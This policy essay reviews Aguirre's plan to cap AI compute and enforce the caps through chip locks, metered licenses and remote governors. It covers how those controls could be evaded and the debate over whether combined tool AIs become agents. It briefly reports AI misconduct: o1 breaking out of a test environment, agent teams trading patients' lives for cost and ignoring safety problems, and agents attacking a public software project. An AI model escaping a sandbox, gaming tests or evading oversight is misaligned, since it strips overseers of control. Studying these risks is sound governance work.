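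A similar dispute concerns Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic did so in late 2025. Each company may simply have sped up when it started large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, Cotra's calculation overstates how much AI is speeding up the search for better methods.

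The loss figures may also exaggerate the change. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test used only a small amount of code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which a test of single predictions does not measure.

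Pachocki wants each company to commit, for safety, not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, this limit would also account for better algorithms and data. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica adds two of Anthropic's concerns, that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Companies also split text into pieces differently and test on different data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss would probably work better as a warning that a compute cap has become too loose than as a replacement for the cap.

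### How the cap moved, and whether any model exceeds it

In February 2024, Aguirre wrote that 10²⁵ FLOP might mark the threshold between AI that competes with people and AI that surpasses them. He left the training cap unspecified, as "N yottaFLOP" (a yottaFLOP is 10²⁴ operations), and gave 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for speed only as examples. The 2025 speed cap is ten thousand times higher than his example, and 10²⁵ FLOP became the reporting threshold for training.

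The Future of Life Institute had already used the number 10²⁷ in its 2023 policy. The lower figure had also become impractical, because a cap there would have outlawed products that millions of people were using, none of which was superhuman in general. No one has derived either number from the compute that superintelligence would need, because, as MIRI stresses, nobody knows how much that is.

The leading companies keep the training compute of their newest models secret, so there is no public confirmation that any model has passed 10²⁷, but it is quite possible that one has. No known model had reached 10²⁶ at the end of 2024. From that level, the largest training run would have to grow 3.2-fold a year to reach 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. Aguirre puts the growth over the previous decade at a factor of 100 million, or about 6.3-fold a year. Growth then slowed, as GPT-5 shows, but Epoch AI expected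 GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Companies should also have enough hardware to reach the cap. AI developers planned to complete campuses of about one gigawatt in 2026, enough power for roughly a million H100 chips. At half their peak speed, that many chips would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 23 days. At least one model is probably now near or over the cap, especially if the total includes compute used for synthetic data and teacher models. A pause at 10²⁷ might therefore stop the leading companies' next training runs.

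### A filter or a ceiling

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. Regulators can estimate compute easily and early, then examine the few models above the threshold and decide what to require of them. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for fixed thresholds to work well. Small models have often outperformed much larger ones.

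Both sides can cite later evidence. DeepSeek-R1 would have fallen below Aguirre's reporting threshold despite its abilities, as Hooker would expect. But the companies with the strongest models are still the ones with the most chips, so a high compute threshold would still identify most of the developers that regulators care about.

Aguirre would use compute to set a ceiling, while Heim and Koessler would use it as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some extra paperwork, whereas a ceiling would prohibit anyone from building it. A ceiling therefore needs a much closer link between compute and danger, and that link has weakened since Aguirre wrote.

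MIRI accepts most of the criticism but still wants a compute cap, set well below the current frontier and combined with limits on research. Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, could use only algorithms that existed before the agreement. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more compute than the cap allows. This is more coherent than capping compute while research continues, but it requires governments to police research as well as chips.

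A cap could speed up research that makes it less effective. Aguirre expects companies that cannot build larger models to put their resources into improving permitted ones. His cap applies to each system, so a company could use its remaining chips for experiments. In a simple model that Cotra uses, researchers and experimental compute contribute equally to the discovery of better methods, so quadrupling that compute with the same number of researchers would double the rate of discovery. The gain would be smaller if the benefits of the best new methods appeared only in training runs larger than the cap allows.

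### Lowering the cap year after year

Aguirre's remedy is an international agency that would lower the cap as algorithms improve. The table shows how far the cap would have to fall to keep the same capability out of reach. It also shows how long one top consumer graphics card would take to reach the cap, starting with a card that performs 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and assuming the cost of computing keeps falling by 30% a year.

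| Years from now | Cap if needs fall 2.5-fold a year | Time on one card | Cap if needs fall threefold a year | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 96,000 years | 10²⁷ | 96,000 years |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 165 years | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 66 years |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10²³ | 104 days | 1.7 × 10²² | 17 days |

The remedy looks feasible for the first five years. A developer would still need dozens of cards running at full speed for more than a year, and in practice many more cards, because they rarely reach full speed and one card has too little memory to train a large model. After ten years, a university department or a determined hobbyist might have enough hardware. MIRI chose 10²² FLOP as its monitoring threshold so that ordinary users would not cross it by accident, but after ten years a single card could cross it in ten days.

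Inspectors enforcing a cap on neural networks would have to watch any hardware that could train one, even if it were used only for games or weather forecasting, which the cap would allow. In 2024, Aguirre expected cryptocurrency mining and scientific supercomputing to be the non-AI industries most affected, and thought most owners of consumer hardware would hardly notice. He has since written that the amount of hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small". He concedes that national control over computing would look a lot like nationalization, but prefers it to governments taking over the most powerful AI.

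The agency would also have to know when to lower the cap. Companies discover better methods in private and may use them for months before anyone outside can measure the effect. Each cut would also make cheating harder to detect, since a cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to hide than one of 100,000. If methods are improving as fast as Cotra's estimate implies, the agency would have to make the five-year cut in two years or less.

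## Whether chips can enforce the caps

The caps would fall every year, and Aguirre wants to enforce them largely through the chips themselves, because advanced chips come from very few factories, whereas software is easy to copy and hide.

### Who makes the chips

*How to not build AGI*, the enforcement chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, names the key companies in the AI chip supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and a few others design them and build the finished hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

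A government with power over one of these steps can set conditions for everyone further down the chain. If the United States required Nvidia to build a lock into its designs, TSMC would reproduce the lock in every chip, and buyers would have few other suppliers. Officials would only have to supervise a handful of companies, rather than every AI developer in the world. Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is also scarce and very hard to produce. He considers chips easier to manage because a manufacturer can build security features into them.

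### How a secret key ties a chip to its software

Each advanced AI chip holds a private key, a number that nobody is supposed to be able to read. The chip signs messages with this key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

When the chip starts up, it can also check its basic software, called firmware, and run it only if it has the manufacturer's valid signature. If the owner deleted a rule from the firmware, the signature would no longer match and the chip would not start. After the check, the chip signs a short summary of the software it has loaded, which lets an inspector remotely identify the chip and the software that controls it. This process is called attestation.

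Phones already work this way. Apple can lock a stolen phone remotely, and the thief can't get around the lock by installing different software. Intel and IBM sell data-center machines with extra capacity that they unlock later for customers who pay. Aguirre says such features have generally proved quite secure. But a government with a secret AI program might spend billions to break a lock, while a phone thief has no reason to spend more than the phone is worth.

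### The five mechanisms

A location check needs only a chip that can sign messages and a trusted server, called a station. The station sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the signed reply arrives 1 millisecond after the station sent the number, the chip is at most 150 km away, because the signal travels both ways. The formula in Aguirre's footnote leaves out the return trip and gives 300 km. This mistake is safe because it only makes the search area four times larger than necessary. The real distance is usually much shorter than 150 km, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light and the equipment adds delays.

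The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip cannot seem nearer than it is. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore, and a station there times their replies. Light needs about 25 milliseconds to reach Shanghai and return, so a reply within 5 milliseconds rules out Shanghai, though the chip could still be in Malaysia. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves little, because the network may be busy. Using several stations can narrow the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls.

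Connection lists would limit the size of a cluster. To train a very large model, thousands of chips have to exchange data at very high speed. Each chip could hold a list of the chips it may connect to and block all other connections. If regulators limited these groups to 1,000 chips, nobody could link 100,000 chips to train one model.

A metered license lets a chip perform a set number of operations before it must stop and wait for new permission. An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so a license for 3 × 10²⁰ operations would last about a week. Tegmark and Omohundro's kill switch works on the same principle.

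Speed limits would stop a model from running faster than a set rate. Connection lists could also do this by keeping chips in small enough groups, since fewer than 100,000 H100s could not exceed the plan's speed cap, whatever software they ran.

Attested training would produce a cryptographic certificate showing which code, which data and how much compute went into a model. The training cap depends on this more than on anything else, because a meter counts operations without showing what they are for. If a large cluster performed 2 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, the meter would show the same total whether the cluster had answered customers' questions with many separate copies of a legal model or trained one illegal model. The certificate would also have to cover the older models that count under Aguirre's accounting rules.

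*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares several ways to prove what a computer has done. A sealed area inside a chip can certify a computation quickly, but everyone has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, doesn't require trust in the hardware, but it takes a great deal of extra computation. Inspectors could instead rerun parts of the training from saved copies of the model, which takes little extra computation but gives only statistical evidence.

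### The remote governor

The remote "governor" that would license clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more would normally be the company that sold the chips. The exchange could work like this:

1. The chips sign a report of how much they have computed and request permission to do more.
2. The governor checks the signatures, adds the new figure to the running total and compares the total with the legal limit.
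3. If everything is in order, the governor signs a license for a fixed number of operations.
4. The chips count down and stop when they reach zero, unless a new license has arrived.

The smallest cluster that would need a license, about 1,000 H100s, would have to run at half speed for about 64 years to reach the training cap. The permission rule would therefore start to apply far below the scale Aguirre wants to prohibit, giving the governor plenty of time to detect a growing cluster.

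One-hour licenses would let the governor stop a dangerous system quickly, but if the governor failed for more than an hour, every data center it serves could shut down. Month-long licenses would avoid this but would let a forbidden training run continue for up to a month.

Several governors could also share control if licenses required signatures from a minimum number of them, as Aguirre suggests. For example, a license might need signatures from any two of the United States, China and an international agency. Neither country could then shut down the other's data centers or approve its own training runs alone.

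### How much of this exists

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of the controls, and that firmware updates could add many of them to existing chips. He relies on reports from the research organizations GovAI, CNAS and RAND, which studied the idea mainly as a way to enforce American export controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), RAND noted that the H100 already counts its operations, its memory use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Designers could add logic that stops the chip when a count reaches a licensed maximum.

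Existing counters on chips help owners measure how their machines perform. A counter used to enforce a cap would have to stay accurate even if the owner tried to falsify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that gives on-chip controls a "low technological readiness" because nobody had built a working prototype.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would seal the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors every instruction and all the data going in or out. The second processor could count operations without double-counting and enforce new rules after the chip had been sold. Because it would have access to the computation itself as well as the operation count, it could also help with attested training.

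The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes cheaper equipment that inspectors could attach to existing machines. Tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the cables between chips could show how hard a cluster was working and how much data its chips exchanged, but not what it was computing. The board found no agreement on whether controls built into the chips could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts thought these controls could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought the task was impossible. Even if the optimists were right, chips with these controls would take several more years to make up most of the world's supply.

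Location checks are much closer to use. IAPS judged that companies could add them through software alone, at fairly low cost. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version that uses features already built into advanced chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check. Only timed signals and physical inspections met the team's standards, which included security against cheating. In the team's simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did.

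Location checks are the mechanism closest to ready, but they are the least useful for enforcing a compute cap. A check can show that a chip is in Arizona, for example, but not whether it is training a prohibited model.

### Chips outside the system

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives a less optimistic view of existing hardware than Aguirre does, arguing that many chips already in use lack the firmware needed to add licenses or location checks later. The gap in enforcement will therefore last until those chips wear out. Developers could also combine old, unregistered chips with new ones, so regulators would see only part of the training run.

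Time would help somewhat. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, older chips would provide only an eighth of it after three years. But the cap is a fixed amount, and an eighth of the world's computing power might still be enough to exceed it.

Scher and colleagues therefore propose finding existing chips and moving them into monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies and police would search for them using sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Finding a campus that uses as much electricity as a city is feasible, but finding a few hundred chips in an ordinary building is much harder. The search would also require far more surveillance than Aguirre suggests when he claims that a few large companies could handle verification.

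Smuggling has already put many chips beyond American control. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If these chips all matched the H100 and worked together at half speed, they would reach the training cap in about 52 days, but many owners hold them. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and trade data to trace several routes that such chips probably took, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it.

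Location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise does not expect them to stop it. A metered license would be a much stronger deterrent, because a smuggled chip would stop working once its license ran out. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would reward people who report illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

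Some diversion involves no smuggling. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with Alibaba as its main customer, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Investigators are still trying to determine how many of those chips went to China. Any that stayed in their approved data centers would have passed a location check, even if Chinese developers were using them over the internet. On November 16 the Commerce Department prohibited Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they are barred from buying. A governor could help enforce such a rule only if it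 could identify the cluster's customers.

China's own chips are a bigger long-term problem, since a governor built into American chips would not limit them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much more computing power the United States will have than Chinese firms in 2030. With strict export controls, the ratio is 17 to 1 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5 to 1 if it grows quickly. If Washington lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, the ratios are 5 to 1 and 3 to 1.

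These ratios matter less for a cap than for a race, because a country with a fifth of America's computing power could still break a limit that a single large campus can reach in a few weeks. Export controls may also weaken the supply chain's leverage over time. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, has argued that tighter controls push China to become self-reliant faster. If he is right, export controls are also encouraging the factories that would make Aguirre's controls avoidable. Aguirre's plan needs China to put equivalent controls in its own chips.

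Training spread over many sites would weaken the plan even if every new chip had a lock. Aguirre's connection lists assume that large training runs need very fast links, which he says is true "at least currently". Researchers are developing methods that need much less communication between sites and can combine different kinds of chips. As those methods improve, a developer could divide a large run among clusters that are each too small to need the governor's permission. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that regulators could prevent this with location checks if manufacturers built them into a high enough share of AI chips. Governments could also require licenses for every advanced chip instead of only for large clusters, but that would cover far more owners than Aguirre intends.

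### Tampering and secrecy

All five mechanisms rely on the private key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its key. Another machine could then answer in the chip's place, and the location check would report the wrong position. They propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences from manufacturing, which would be harder to copy than a key. In small tests, their method recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy. They have not yet shown that it works for hundreds of thousands of chips, or for chips that have aged.

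The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-resistant hardware, but argues that even an imperfect check would deter large smuggling projects, because a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good defense of export controls, which can tolerate some leakage. It is less reassuring for a ban on superintelligence, which a single evasion by a well-funded state could defeat.

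Better AI could also weaken the cryptography behind the signatures. McGuire notes that in early December the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because AI had put current systems at risk. If an attacker could forge the signatures that chips and governors exchange, all five mechanisms would fail. Designers would need to build chips that can switch to a new signature method, since replacing millions of chips would take years.

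Companies and governments also worry about what the controls would reveal. Aguirre would let the governor see only usage figures, never data or models, and would open the reporting software to public inspection. But usage figures can be sensitive too. A competitor might infer from a sudden jump that a company had begun training its next model, and the location of a military cluster could be a state secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff". Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, can help by letting two parties run an agreed program on their private data and see only the result. The board warns that this protection may not withstand every attack by a state.

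### Verification between rival states

The law can require an American company to accept an American governor, but China would have no reason to trust one. Chinese officials would suspect that a chip designed in California contained a hidden way to spy on them or switch the chip off, and American officials would suspect that Chinese chips contained a way to ignore the limits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore wants experts from several countries to examine the hardware and software together. These experts would also have to check that the finished chips matched the approved design.

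Rival states could also jointly build and guard data centers. Each would have its own inspectors on site, so they would depend less on the chips resisting tampering. This would suit a few very large training runs better than everyday commercial use.

The board's most practical suggestion, which needs no new chips, is for developers to notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Cloud companies would check for that notice before providing the computers. The board considers this technically feasible. This would reveal many large projects early, but it would do little to stop a government with its own data centers from hiding a project. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China also gather their own intelligence, so that neither has to rely on the other's reports.

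### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest American law has come to any of these measures. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025 to stop AI chips from reaching China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro Computer of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

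In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) listed the Chip Security Act among three chip bills headed for the Senate's annual defense bill. Negotiations continued into the winter. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text in December, and McGuire thinks Congress will probably pass three measures to strengthen export controls by the end of the year. The act had not become law as of December 5.

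The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Timed signals would qualify, but so would periodic inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips back in time for the visit. The rule would also cover only exported chips, so a company could train a model of any size in Texas without triggering it.

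The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features would give attackers another way into the systems that rely on these chips. Nvidia has said publicly that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* responds that the bill forbids these. But the passage it quotes says only that the law does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence.

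Nvidia's objection is much stronger against Aguirre's plan, because a license that lapses is a kill switch. Anyone who stole the governor's signing key might be able to stop data centers that hospitals and banks depend on, or approve a forbidden training run. Requiring keys from several governors would reduce this danger, but any such system could still stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

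Chipmakers seem to object less to location checks in private than in public. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Rep. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia has not said whether the tool could prevent smuggling, and because its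 use is optional, it is unlikely to catch customers who smuggle chips.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a license to operate an advanced AI chip, and someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. That would bring American law much closer to Aguirre's metered licenses, although nobody has yet shown a chip that can enforce such a license against a determined owner.

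## Whether combined tools become autonomous general agents

Even if chips enforced the caps perfectly, a company could connect several legal AI systems into one that the plan would prohibit if it were built as a single system. Aguirre recommends combining systems this way, so his plan depends on the combinations remaining tools. People argued about whether advanced AI could remain a tool long before capable general models existed to test.

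### The dispute from 2012 to 2019

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, now called MIRI, for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. He gave the counterexample of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver can ignore it.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can keep the intelligence without the autonomy. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in practically all existing software and would probably be possible in AGI.

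Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that explaining the result is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, so a useful tool has to select what to tell people. If it selects explanations by their effect on the reader, it may learn to mislead. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software, such as a car's stability control, acts without asking the user. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but thought making one safe would take much the same expertise as making a safe agent.

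*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI looking for the best plan must consider all its owner's resources, including itself. The best plan may be to let the AI act, in which case an owner who refuses would have to settle for a worse one.

The blogger Gwern Branwen went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents will beat tools both in the market and in intelligence. The market argument relies on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. Suppose a job takes an hour, including six minutes for a person to check the AI's work. However fast the AI gets, the check still takes six minutes, so the job can never become more than ten times faster. A competitor that skips the check doesn't have this limit. Gwern gives the example of chess contests in which people team up with programs. From about 2007, teams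 increasingly won because of human mistakes on the other side.

On intelligence, Gwern argues that acting helps an AI learn. An AI that chooses which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to try can learn more than one given a fixed data set. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so its options include everything a tool can do, and adding options never makes the best one worse. The proof is correct for the best possible agent, but a real agent might do worse than a tool because it has to learn when not to act, as Gwern acknowledges.

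One reply is that most of an AI's intelligence comes from training a huge model on fixed data, and an agent is a fairly thin layer on top. This described GPT-4 well. But OpenAI's later gains from reinforcement learning are good evidence for Gwern's view of learning. They are weaker evidence against tool AI, because a company can train a model by letting it act in a simulation and then sell a version that only gives advice.

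Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether anyone would need a general agent. His argument has four steps:

1. People value AI for the services it provides, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft, and no single service requires every ability.
2. Demand for new services requires a way to develop them, which can itself be an AI service.
3. Any technology that could produce a self-improving AGI could more easily produce and improve separate services.
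4. An AGI agent would therefore add little that a full range of services could not provide.

A translation service can be both intelligent and limited. To translate superbly, it might need to know a great deal about chemistry and history, but its task ends with each text, so it gains nothing by pursuing long-term plans. Drexler also expected leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because the stakes are high, speed matters less than in battle or trading, and people can evaluate an AI's advice. Aguirre's imaginary chief executive, who ends up approving whatever the AI suggests, is a direct counterexample.

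Companies now sell general agents in large numbers, so the claim that they add little looks weaker than it did in 2019. Drexler did allow for agents with limited tasks, and argued mainly against agents that rewrite themselves. In 2023 he still thought his model described AI development quite well, though language models had turned out very different from anything he expected. But he conceded in his report that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents, and that people will probably build AGI unless someone actively prevents it.

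### Aguirre's conditions and admissions

Keep The Future Human would let a composite system be both highly general and highly capable, as long as no component is close to AGI and people can follow how the components work together. But if a program selects each component's next task and acts on the results, the composite can have all three AGI properties even if no single part has all three.

Aguirre admits in a footnote that pushing any one of the three properties very hard tends to increase the others. He had already expected autonomy to be easy to add. In February 2024, he estimated a 90% chance that AI would reach a high human level of agency through a combination of known techniques, and only a 5% chance that it would do so through scaling alone.

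In the 2024 version, Aguirre also made the more serious admission that permitted systems, once sufficiently developed and networked together, might already be enough to create superhuman AI, with many of the same risks. He thought the result would probably be much easier to manage than a single giant network, provided its designers made it easy to interpret and monitor. His speed limit would help less here, because it would apply to each component without limiting the number of components. Elsewhere in the text, he said that many highly capable systems running fast in parallel and sharing what they learn would probably count as highly superhuman.

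### What scaffolding adds

In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts and scaffolding. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. For most methods the answer was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. By that measure, scaffolding could make a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP perform some tasks as well as one trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Aguirre's cap. The gains were measured on particular tasks, so scaffolding may not improve a model's general ability as much.

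Microsoft found a smaller gain in accuracy when it tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in 2025. OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed about 79% of a set of difficult cases on its own. With Microsoft's scaffolding, it diagnosed about 80%, and the cost of medical tests fell by 70%. When Microsoft set up the system for maximum accuracy, it diagnosed 85.5%. Scaffolding had less room to improve o3's answers because o3 was already good at the task.

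By 2026 it was harder to tell how much scaffolding contributed and how much the model did, because developers were training models to use tools and carry out long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it act more like an agent, whether or not its developers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. If this tendency is general, the passive components Aguirre wants will become harder to keep passive as they improve.

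### AGI from many lesser agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, considers how AGI might emerge without anyone building a single AI that qualifies. In this scenario, which the paper calls "patchwork AGI", agents with different skills would pass tasks to one another, and together they could do anything that people routinely do.

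They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent manages the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyze them. Together, the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Companies have a reason to build such groups, because a cheap specialized agent is often good enough for a task that would be expensive to give to a leading model. Common communication standards also help agents from different companies work together.

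A patchwork AGI might have no single owner and no clear starting date. It could develop gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. It could include people, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They would also look for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

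This scenario is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally. Single models have also improved a lot since the paper appeared in December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues noted then that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person three hours. The leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, so one of them could probably write the whole financial report. A patchwork of specialists is therefore less necessary than it seemed a year ago. Aguirre's caps could make a patchwork more attractive again, because they would limit single models much more than they would limit connections between models.

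Tomašev and colleagues agree with Aguirre that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate the exchanges between agents even if they cannot read an agent's reasoning. For example, a barrier could stop an agent that runs code from directly requesting private data from another agent. Automatic circuit breakers could slow or stop the network if activity suddenly increased. Each agent would have a digital identity linked to a legal owner.

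These controls would work best in a closed market where every agent had to follow the rules, but the agents that attacked a public software project during AISI's July 2026 test were on the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a very capable system might manipulate the people who check its output, or give them more than they could check.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

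Checking every component may not be enough to make a combined system safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model on the same job. In each team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts and assigned each to a different coder.

In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test set contained artificial records for 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and every missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

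No program could meet both goals. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program never treated anyone unnecessarily. An average of $1,000 would pay for treating only 14 patients. The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to give up to save money.

Teams usually sacrificed more lives than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, so these results may not mean that stronger models make worse teams.

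Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which also affects groups of people. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Having agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file.

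These results are awkward for Aguirre because an agent that stays within its assigned task is behaving as a good tool should. The teams worked using written instructions and shared files, so people could have followed much of what they did, but this did not make the agents choose more safely. The remedy gave one agent responsibility for everything, which made it less like a limited tool. A person could take that role instead, which would suit Aguirre's plan better, but an agent had it in these tests. The experiments measured how teams choose between conflicting goals, so the results are not evidence that teams become AGI.

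### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that the system's function was still unknown. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

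The search shows how much work a team could do under Aguirre's caps. Anthropic has not said how much compute the agents used. If each one ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the top of Aguirre's estimate for a model like GPT-4 working at human speed, together they would have run at 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, slightly less than a tenth of the speed cap. In 21 hours they would have used about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the 10²⁷ FLOP cap on total compute. They could have continued at that speed for more than three years before reaching that cap, not counting the compute used to train the model.

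The agents worked for a total of nearly 20,000 hours in less than a day. At human speed, that is about ten years of full-time work for one person. The plan would require Anthropic to report the system, since its speed was more than nine times the reporting threshold. But neither cap would have prevented the search unless training the model had already used almost all of the 10²⁷ FLOP allowed.

A search of public databases may be the kind of scientific work that Aguirre wants tools to do. But the same number of agents could search for weaknesses in hospital computers, and the compute figures would look the same.

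### The risk tier of a current agent
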